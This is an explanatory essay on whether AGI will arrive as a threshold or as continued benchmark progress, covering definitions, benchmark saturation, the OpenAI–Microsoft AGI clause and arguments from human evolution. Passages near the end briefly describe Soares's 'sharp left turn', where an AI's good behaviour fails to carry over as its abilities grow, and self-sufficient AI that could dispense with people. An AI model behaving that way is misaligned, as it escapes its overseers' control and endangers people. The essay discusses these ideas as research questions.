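# Is AGI a Threshold Event or a Continuation of Benchmark Progress?

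## What would it mean for AGI to be a threshold event?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several of the largest AI companies name it as their goal, and much of the public argument about AI is about when it will arrive. Some researchers expect a distinct change, after which AI systems will differ in kind from earlier ones. Others expect systems to keep improving much as they have, without a clear date on which AGI arrives. A third group thinks the term is too vague for the question to have an answer.

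Part of this disagreement is about the world. Another part comes from the word "threshold", which people use for at least four different claims.

### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for a person in almost any operation. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the first use, but the term spread from a second, independent coinage. In 2001 or 2002 (accounts differ), Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI, as he explained in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel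 on AGI as a Field*. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

The futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" to mean roughly the same thing as AGI. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using that term. First, its opposite is "weak AI", an insulting name for a program like IBM's Deep Blue, which had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess. Second, philosophers were already using "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

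The new term was also meant to contrast with systems like Deep Blue. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, gives more ordinary examples of narrow AI, such as programs that read zip codes, catch card fraud or filter spam. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes "AGI" as an attempt to return the field to its original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, remembers the term as a way to disparage everybody else's work. Either way, it marked a contrast, and because every existing program was plainly narrow, nobody needed to settle where "general" began.

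### What a benchmark measures, and when it stops

Researchers track AI progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a hard one with 50 research-level mathematics problems, written by professional mathematicians, some of which can take an expert weeks. Epoch AI published two as samples and scored models on the other 48. The tester gives the model each problem in a standard prompt, with whatever tools the rules allow (here, web search and code execution), and a grader checks the final answer. The score is the share of correct answers, so each problem is worth about two percentage points. GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13%, or six problems. The runner-up solved five, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

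A score can also change while the model stays the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two problems, one of them in its own grader, and corrected earlier results. It also lists reasons why OpenAI's in-house FrontierMath scores might differ from Epoch's: a stronger harness (the software around the model that handles its tools and repeated calls), more computing time per answer, or a different subset of the problems.

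The Tier 4 record later rose to 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% on a revised version of the tier. A test with scores this high is saturated, meaning the best systems are too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, turn this into a measurement. They take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score, $s_1 - s_5$, and divide it by the error that chance alone would put into that gap on a test of that size. Calling the result $R$, they define a saturation index

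$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

which runs from 0 (the top models are clearly different) to 1 (nobody can tell them apart). To keep huge tests from dominating, they count a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Take a test of 400 questions, which counts as 20. If the top five models range from 70% to 90%, the index is about 0.07. If they range from 95% to 97%, it is about 0.90. Of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

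The index can be high even when models score poorly, so the definition also has to consider how high the scores are. If the top five models on the same test all score between 18% and 20%, the formula gives about 0.97, higher than for the test that the models have nearly finished. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation, and reserve "saturation" for tests where the leading scores are also close to the ceiling. They add that a ceiling score may mean that models have mastered the task, or only that the test can't measure further improvement.

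Saturation describes how particular models perform on a particular test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom collected 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, the model that saturated Tier 4, solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

### Four claims in one word

Put a pan of water on a stove that supplies heat at a constant rate. The thermometer climbs steadily from 20 °C.

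If a cook calls water "hot" from 50 °C upward, nothing special happens to the water as it passes 50. AGI could be a threshold in the same way, if somebody writes down a standard and a system one day meets it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models capability $x$ on a scale from 0 (today) to 1 (the limit of the current research approach). The modeller chooses 0.50 as the level for AGI and 0.80 for superintelligence, rather than deriving them from the model. In the baseline version, where AI does not speed up its own development, $x$ first reaches the AGI level after $1/r$ years and the superintelligence level after $4/r$, where $r$ is the yearly rate of progress. Going from AGI to superintelligence covers less of the scale than going from today to AGI but takes three times as long, because progress gets harder near the limit. Progress does not change abruptly at 0.50,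 so moving the AGI level to 0.45 would make the date of AGI earlier without changing how the technology develops.

At 100 °C, water turns from liquid to vapour as its molecules separate. This changes its internal structure, but the earlier thermometer readings give no sign of the change, since the step from 98 to 99 looks just like the step from 58 to 59. While the water boils, the reading stays at 100 even though the stove keeps adding heat, because all of that heat goes into separating the molecules. The corresponding claim about AI is that general intelligence needs a different internal way of working, for instance one general method in place of many special-purpose ones.

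If someone takes the pan of water off the stove at 20 °C and adds an equal amount of water just off the boil, the temperature jumps to about 60 °C within seconds. This is a discontinuity, a jump well above what the past trend predicted, even though the water is still liquid. In AI, a discontinuity would be a jump of this kind in ability plotted against time or computing power, whatever its cause.

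Finally, AI could improve smoothly and still have sudden consequences, if employers, armies or markets react all at once when it becomes good enough for some purpose. In the same way, if the thermometer were wired to a switch that cut the power to the whole house at 80 °C, the lights would go out suddenly even though nothing special happens to the water at that temperature.

Yearly scores on a test can hide or show the same four things. These are invented:

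| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady series (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Series with a jump (%) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 83 | 85 | 86 |

The steady series fits three quite different stories. In the first, a committee has defined AGI as a score of 50%, so AGI arrives in year 5 and only the news coverage changes. In the second, the systems of the first four years recall solutions to similar problems, while those from year 5 onward work the answers out. That is a deep change, but the score still rises by ten points a year because the test counts only right answers. In the third, a firm keeps its human staff until the score reaches 70% in year 7, then dismisses them all, though the systems improved no faster that year than in any other.

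In the second series, the score in year 5 is 80%, while the trend predicted 50%. The trend would have reached 80% in year 8, so the jump equals three years of progress at the earlier rate. But the developer may only have spent several times the usual amount on computing power for a system of the same design. The jump could also happen without anyone having defined AGI as a particular score or used the system for anything.

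These claims can all be true together. When water boils, the change from liquid to gas expands it more than a thousandfold, which can blow the lid off a pot. Many people who expect a threshold have a similar sequence in mind, in which a system starts working in a new way internally, its abilities jump as a result, and upheaval follows. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for all of them.

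### The two positions

Those who expect a reorganisation can accept every benchmark result and still deny that AGI is any closer. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) observes that benchmarks mostly measure competence in closed worlds, with well-specified tasks and known answers, whereas talk of AGI implies competence in open ones. On this view, general intelligence depends on solving particular problems. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six: hierarchical planning, continual learning (picking up lasting new skills after training has ended), learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The essay also denies that language models have made progress on any of them, but the position requires only that scores can rise a long way without a solution to whichever problem turns out to matter.

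A thermometer is a good guide to when a kettle will boil only for someone who knows the boiling point, which drops from 100 °C at sea level to about 70 °C on the summit of Everest because the air pressure is lower. A forecaster who sees an AI score 90% on a benchmark doesn't know at what score a reorganisation would happen, whether something the test doesn't measure could change that score, or whether there is such a point at all. The last uncertainty weakens the case for predicting a reorganisation as much as the case for extrapolating from scores.

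The opposing position starts from the term "AGI" itself, which Toner calls a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AGI was far off, these ideas seemed to describe a single point. If AI had improved evenly, a system would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But AI's abilities turned out to be jagged, far above people's at some tasks and below them at others, so years may separate meeting one definition from meeting another. Today's systems are already inside the cloud. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term as undefined and unmeasurable.

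In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend this point by contrasting AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They argue that AGI will have neither property. If AGI were so momentous, they say, its arrival should be obvious, yet people disagree about whether it has already happened. In jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*, Jasmine Sun expects a company to declare AGI, people to argue about it online, and the world to look much the same the next morning.

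These two positions are largely compatible. One is about what happens inside AI systems and the other is about a word and what follows from applying it, so someone could believe both that a reorganisation lies ahead and that "AGI" is a bad name for it. Toner comes close to this view. She advises anyone who wants to predict a "phase change" to name the milestone that would trigger it, such as fully automated AI research or AI as adaptable as people. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI which improves itself might bring some discontinuities in impact, and point out that definitions of AGI do not capture this. They make a strong case against the label, but a much weaker one against thresholds in general.

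### What would count as evidence

A threshold set by definition is the easiest kind to check, provided the definition is precise. Burnell and colleagues, for example, propose testing a system on ten cognitive faculties, from perception to social cognition, and comparing it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system that scored above the median on all ten would have crossed a clear threshold. They also treat intelligence as continuous, so crossing the threshold need not change anything else. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) go further in *From AGI to ASI* and argue that on a continuum the AGI threshold needs no exact position. Legg, who coined the term "AGI", is an author of both papers.

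Reaching a set score on a test could not show that a system had reorganised. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system gets its answers, but that is what a reorganisation would change. Researchers would have to observe one mechanism replacing another inside networks as they learn, or find tasks on which the old mechanism fails and the new one succeeds. A smooth curve on familiar tests is not evidence against such a change, since the water's temperature also rose smoothly.

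Detecting a jump in ability requires a long record on one scale, but a single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they approach its maximum score. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* warns that benchmark scores rarely have natural units, so equal gains may not be equal progress, and scores cannot show what fraction of the way to AGI a model has come. A rise from 98% to 99%, for example, is one percentage point but halves the remaining errors. A claimed discontinuity is much more convincing if it also appears when progress is measured in hours of work or money.

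Sudden consequences would appear in records of employment, output, the pace of research or serious accidents. A sharp break in one of those records soon after an unremarkable gain in ability would be evidence of a threshold. It would also be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that the effects will spread over decades while businesses and laws adapt. Genewein and colleagues leave the pace open, anywhere from months to decades. They suggest that if AI progress keeps accelerating, which they say cannot be ruled out, breakthroughs in many areas of science and technology might set off a series of large changes in society rather than a "single transformative step change".

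## Is AGI defined well enough to have an arrival date?

OpenAI has used at least three definitions of AGI. Its 2018 charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Toner's list of competing definitions includes another from OpenAI, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A contract with Microsoft reportedly contained a third, based on profit. A system could meet one definition but not another. For example, it might be smarter than every doctor and lawyer but do very little of their work because no hospital or court allowed it to practise.

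### What would count as arrival

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd interprets the charter as requiring that employers would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. Todd judged in early 2026 that AGI had clearly not arrived by that standard. But "most" in the charter could also mean a little over half of all work by value, which would bring the date forward, perhaps by years.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single AGI threshold with a series of levels. It grades systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task, and generality, meaning how many tasks they can do. A system that matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks is "competent AGI". At the 90th percentile it is "expert AGI", and a system that outperforms everyone is superintelligent. The paper placed the chatbots of the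 time at a lower level, "emerging AGI", and Todd reports that a 2025 update left current systems there. Autonomy has a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, because people decide how much freedom to give a system. OpenAI's charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, so a highly able system that always worked under supervision could be AGI by the paper's definition but not by OpenAI's.

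DeepMind's March 2026 framework, from Burnell and colleagues, compares AI with a cross-section of adults rather than with skilled ones. This makes the standard easier to meet in specialised work, because the median accountant is better at accounts than the median adult. But the framework requires more breadth, because a system below the human median on even one of its ten faculties counts as having a significant weakness. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, which could match almost anyone in the sample. A forecaster could reasonably use either the median or the 99th percentile as the threshold for AGI. Nobody could have run the whole test when the framework was published, because existing benchmarks had large gaps in metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

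The most exact proposal is *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. The ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100% represents the human level. GPT-5 scored 57%. Todd reports that it was close to human level on knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, but far below it on speed, memory and the processing of images and sound.

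That total does not measure how much of the work toward AGI is done. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing new memories would score 90%, but the last ten points might take one year or twenty, depending on how hard the memory problem is. Todd also doubts that 100% would be enough, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

All these definitions measure AI against people. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). Todd defends the choice on economic grounds. He argues that AI with narrower abilities than people's remains a tool that makes them more productive, whereas AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

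Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google goes further than Goertzel and drops the required level of ability from the definition of AGI. He told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. On this view, AGI arrived several years ago with those models.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested, against several families of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only where task performance was the criterion. It failed under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and under François Chollet's, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Under the economic definition, the claim could not be decided without evidence that AI was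 replacing labour. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the disagreement but does not measure it. It does show that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans and tasks are meant, and what tools and time are allowed.

### Impact, internals and behaviour

In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three groups, based on AI's impact on the world, its internals, or its behaviour in controlled settings. They find a fatal flaw in each group.

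OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI meeting this definition would unquestionably matter, but they deny that the definition describes an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they say society should not and will not do. A laboratory test of the AI could not settle that question. They distinguish capability, which is a property of the system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. They argue that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mixes the two in his description of "powerful AI" by listing the ability to prove unsolved theorems alongside permission to order materials and direct experiments.

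People could therefore recognise AGI of this kind only in retrospect, after AI had spread through the economy. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants a warning, but it doesn't prevent AGI from having an arrival date. For example, the committee of economists that dates American recessions announced in December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007.

Some definitions of AGI are based on a system's internals, meaning whether it understands causes, plans and picks up skills as people do. These are hard to observe. Since Alan Turing proposed his conversation test in 1950, researchers have used behaviour as a stand-in for humanlike thought, and engineers have kept building systems that pass the tests without having those internals. Narayanan and Kapoor set these definitions aside because they care about AI's effects, which they expect to arrive long before AI is humanlike in every respect.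 That explains their own choice, but it is no objection to the definitions for someone who wants to know whether AI will start working in a different way.

The most common definitions of AGI are based on behaviour, usually measured by benchmark scores. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A system can meet such a standard on a particular day. But developers can work towards the test and pass it with a system that is of little use for anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a much better version of o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that could search the web and run code. The improved version would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess engine, and it might satisfy several definitions of AGI while still failing at many real jobs.

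All three complaints stem from the same difficulty. People care about AGI because of its expected effects, but to recognise it when it arrives they have to define it by properties of the system, and Narayanan and Kapoor think those properties are only weakly linked to the effects. A more precise definition does not strengthen that link.

### Why the vagueness matters more now

Toner's fuzzy cloud of definitions was good enough to indicate a direction when AI was far from meeting any of them. As AI gets closer, the definition has to be more precise, just as a driver going from New York to Los Angeles needs a street address only on reaching the suburbs.

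How much the vagueness costs a forecaster depends on the speed of progress. If two definitions lie a distance $\Delta x$ apart on one scale, and AI climbs that scale at $v$ per year, their arrival dates differ by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\Delta x}{v}$$

If two definitions of AGI are 20 points apart and progress is 10 points a year, their arrival dates are two years apart. At 40 points a year, the dates are six months apart, and the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived would soon end.

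Jaggedness makes this calculation unworkable because abilities no longer share one scale or improve at one speed. Suppose AI reaches human level in knowledge in year 3, in reasoning in year 5, in vision in year 8 and in lasting memory in year 14. If AGI means human level on at least half of these abilities, it arrives in year 5. If it means most of them, it arrives in year 8, and if it means all of them, in year 14. Fast progress in knowledge and reasoning doesn't bring these dates closer together, since the last date depends on the slowest ability.

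Toner thinks the term "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly not human-level in most. She suggests that people who mean only that AI still has a long way to go talk about "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but still far enough off to indicate a direction. For those who expect a phase change, she offers two possible triggers besides automated AI research and humanlike adaptability. One is AI that deserves moral consideration, which should change how people treat it. The other is self-sufficient AI, which would no longer need people for energy, chips or anything else and could therefore dispense with them.

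The forecaster Ajeya Cotra worked out the last of these in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and keep the electricity on. An AI able to do all this would not qualify while people still ran the power stations. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage, because she expects companies to automate the whole chain within a couple of years of being able to, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

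Cotra thought such a population possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, and guessed that many people who say AGI is already here would find this view absurd. A good forecasting target should make such disagreements clear, and the term "AGI" obscures them. Her target is still imprecise, because she expected an ambiguous period in which people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

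### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, the definition of AGI had large financial stakes for Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the companies' statements to trace what followed. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI.

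The charter's definition was the only public one, and it is hard to imagine a court applying it. In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement used a financial test instead. Under that test, AGI would exist once OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This is far more precise than the charter's definition, but a product of ordinary intelligence could pass it if it were popular enough.

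On 28 October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models would run through 2032 and include "post-AGI" models, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. OpenAI would also stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue when the panel verified AGI, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). In February 2026 the two companies confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged.

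Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the trigger and replaced the panel's decision with fixed dates. Under the amended agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft's licence runs through 2032 and the revenue payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms.

This may partly be an admission that nobody could say when AGI had arrived, but the companies gave predictability as their reason, and the trigger was one item in a larger deal that also made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider. A contract can still work with a vague term. Courts regularly apply words like "reasonable", and a panel could have done the same with "AGI". But different definitions would have given different dates, so the panel would have had to choose one.

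Under the 2025 terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments and some of Microsoft's rights, so each company had a financial interest in the verdict. After the terms changed in April 2026, OpenAI could announce AGI without consulting a panel, and doing so would not affect any payments.

### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes him as saying, "I think we're there." When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term no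 longer had any contractual effect and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes the exchange in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Brockman, who announced the AGI era, discussed the threshold in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought AI would cross most people's threshold somewhere in a range of three models, from the one before Astra to the one after it.

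Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, notes that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. He based the first on the popularity of AI agents.

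The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded within days in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It said that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. The society therefore compared Astra's results with tests proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, an employment test, a coffee test devised by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and a list of ten hard tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would count success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

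Astra's published scores included 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 41% on AutomationBench, and nobody had tested it on some of the other proposed measures. The society also asked which system was being judged. Around the same time, OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company said that a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had only formalised and verified it. One model's abilities do not automatically count towards the generality of another model from the same company.

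Goertzel, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. The arrival date also moves when people change how they judge machines. Musser observes that AI researchers used to set a harder standard whenever a machine met the old one, while the leading laboratories now try to erase the distinction between machine and human.

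Earlier claims of arrival, which Musser, Narayanan and Kapoor and Planned Obsolescence report, rested on different grounds again:

| Claim made | By | About | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig | Language models of the time | They could do things they were not directly trained to do |
| April 2025 | Tyler Cowen, economist | OpenAI's o3 | If people know AGI when they see it, he has seen it |
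| Late 2025 | Dean Ball, policy writer | Claude Opus 4.5 | It basically meets OpenAI's charter definition |
| September 2026 | Greg Brockman | GPT-6 Astra | Personal judgement |

### Does a vague word rule out a threshold?

A vague word can refer to a sharp change. "Flood" is vague, and an insurer, a farmer and a hydrologist might disagree about how much water on the ground counts as one. If a dam breaks above a valley, their disagreement hardly matters, because the water passes all three thresholds within the hour.

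A precise definition can set a threshold at a point where nothing distinctive happens, like a cook's rule that water is hot from 50 °C. The $100 billion test for AGI almost certainly set such a threshold, since nothing about a system changes when its potential profits go from $99 billion to $100 billion.

The timing of claims that AGI has arrived is modest evidence against a sudden leap in every AI ability at once between 2023 and 2026. Such a leap would have met most of the definitions together, and the claims would have clustered around one system. Instead, they are spread over almost three years and at least four systems. This evidence is only modest because the claimants used different standards and some of them had something to sell. It also reveals little about the definitions that AI has yet to meet. If the remaining abilities are missing for the same reason, a single advance could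 satisfy several of the most demanding definitions in quick succession.

The definitional objection rules out only one of the four senses of "threshold", the idea of AGI as one agreed standard with one arrival date. Better test results cannot answer the objection, because the rival definitions measure different things. Each definition that is exact enough can still have its own date. AGI as Hendrycks and colleagues define it would arrive when a system scored 100%, but a forecast of that date would not be a forecast of when Cotra's self-sufficient population would arrive.

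The definition of "AGI" doesn't affect whether AI systems will change in how they work internally or jump in measured ability, so Narayanan and Kapoor can't rule out either change just because the term is vague. Their case against sudden effects rests on a separate claim, that businesses and institutions take decades to absorb a technology.

Most sudden consequences would not depend on the term "AGI" either, since an employer who replaces staff with AI cares about what it can do and what it costs. The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI was an exception. Under its 2025 terms, a panel's verdict that AGI had been reached could have stopped payments between the companies on a particular day, even if no AI system had just changed. The companies have since amended the contract to remove that condition.

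## Why might general intelligence require a reorganisation that better scores do not bring closer?

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computation, argues that a mind either can create explanations or cannot, and that getting better at other tasks does not bring it closer to creating them. He models this on the universality of computers, which a few logic gates can illustrate.

An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes either gate's output from 1 to 0, so the same is true of any circuit made only of these gates. Such a circuit therefore can't detect that exactly one of two inputs is 1, which a computer has to do to add binary numbers. The best it can do is match a single OR gate, which gives the right answer in three of the four possible cases and fails when both inputs are 1. Adding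 a million more AND and OR gates wouldn't raise the score above 75%. If the circuit can also include NOT gates, which turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, there is a circuit for every rule that turns a fixed number of inputs into an output.

### Deutsch on explanation

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch uses the word "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, he describes thinking as guesswork followed by criticism. Nobody can say in advance what a good explanation will look like, so a thinker has no fixed target and revises its aims as it goes. Programs such as chess engines do have a fixed target. Chess engines have improved since 1948 by concentrating ever more narrowly on moves likely to lead to checkmate, whereas an AGI could play for an amusing position instead, or invent a new game. Deutsch concludes that adding one predetermined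 function after another will never produce generality. He also sees no reason to think that a program is closer to being a person if it keeps a human judge unsure for longer whether it is human.

He uses universality to argue that nothing lies above the human level either. A computer with a universal set of basic operations can reproduce the computations of any other computer, given enough time and memory, so people could in principle think anything that an AGI could.

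For computers, universality is a mathematical result. Nobody has proved anything similar about explanation, listed its basic operations, or shown that a mind missing one of them could not make up for it with practice. Ordinary computers are already universal, so whatever AI lacks must be in the software. The comparison also doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. An engineer with only AND and OR gates can't build an adding machine, however many gates they use, but adding NOT gates would let them build any logic circuit.

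Natural selection is a problem for the premise about fixed targets, because it favours whatever reproduces and it produced people. If selection by a fixed criterion produced thinkers once, training on a fixed objective might too. Deutsch considers whether programs could evolve into an AGI in a virtual world, and his main objection is that the experiment would cause vast suffering.

Deutsch doubts that anyone can test for AGI as they would test software. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that people recognise one another as general intelligences by their histories, and that human thinking "is primarily about choosing motivations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity,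 and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence.

### The human case

The best-known evidence for a sudden change comes from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout. Yet chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks, while people have landed on the moon. If a modest change in a brain could make that much difference, a modest change in an AI might too. Benchmark scores might not predict the result, just as tests of simple tool use would not have predicted the moon landing.

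In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drew on human evolution to forecast a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities would begin to carry over to many subjects at once. Human abilities carried over from the savannah to spaceflight in this way, even though evolution never selected anyone for rocketry. His main worry was that the AI's good behaviour would not carry over with its abilities, just as people invented contraception although natural selection had shaped them to reproduce.

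Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already answered the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay on the speed of AI progress. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change that would have made them much better at both could go unused for millions of years. AI developers do select for useful abilities, and they tend to find the easy improvements early. Christiano therefore expects that before any AI is extremely good at something valuable, a slightly worse AI will already be doing it. This reply works best for abilities that developers can recognise and measure, and is weaker if the crucial ability looks useless until it is nearly complete.

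Another reply is that the human advantage lies mostly in culture. In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to chimpanzees and to two-year-old children. The two groups did about equally well on tasks involving space, quantities and tools, but the children were far better at learning from others. A small difference in that one skill can have huge effects over time. Suppose each generation keeps a fraction $r$ of the knowledge $S$ that it inherits, and makes discoveries equal to a fraction $g$ of it:

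$$S_{n+1} = (r + g)\,S_n$$

Suppose each generation adds new knowledge equal to 2% of what it inherits ($g$ = 2%). If people keep 97% of what they inherit, knowledge shrinks by 1% per generation, and after 1,000 generations almost nothing is left. If they keep 99%, it grows by 1% per generation, and after 1,000 generations they have about 21,000 times as much as at the start. A psychologist who tested individuals from the two populations would hardly notice the difference in retention.

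The model still has a threshold, at $r + g = 1$, but it applies to the population and not to any single mind. This fits the historical timing better than a sudden change in the brain does. Our species is about 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and the steam engine about 300. Deutsch accepts that almost nothing changed for hundreds of thousands of years, and blames cultures that suppressed new ideas in people already capable of having them. On that account, an AI could cross his threshold and achieve nothing remarkable for a long time.

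The cultural explanation also weakens the analogy with AI. Language models train on human writing, so they begin with most of the knowledge that people took thousands of generations to accumulate. They can't repeat the human jump merely by starting to learn from others, though they could still gain a great deal if they began adding to that knowledge themselves.

### A line that AI may already have crossed

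Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that generality is binary. Most animals have special-purpose skills that suit their surroundings. People also have a mechanism for building a model of an unfamiliar subject and planning within it. Ruthenis holds that such a mechanism either works on any subject or is not general, and that the language models of the time lacked it. More special-purpose skills would raise their scores without giving them this mechanism.

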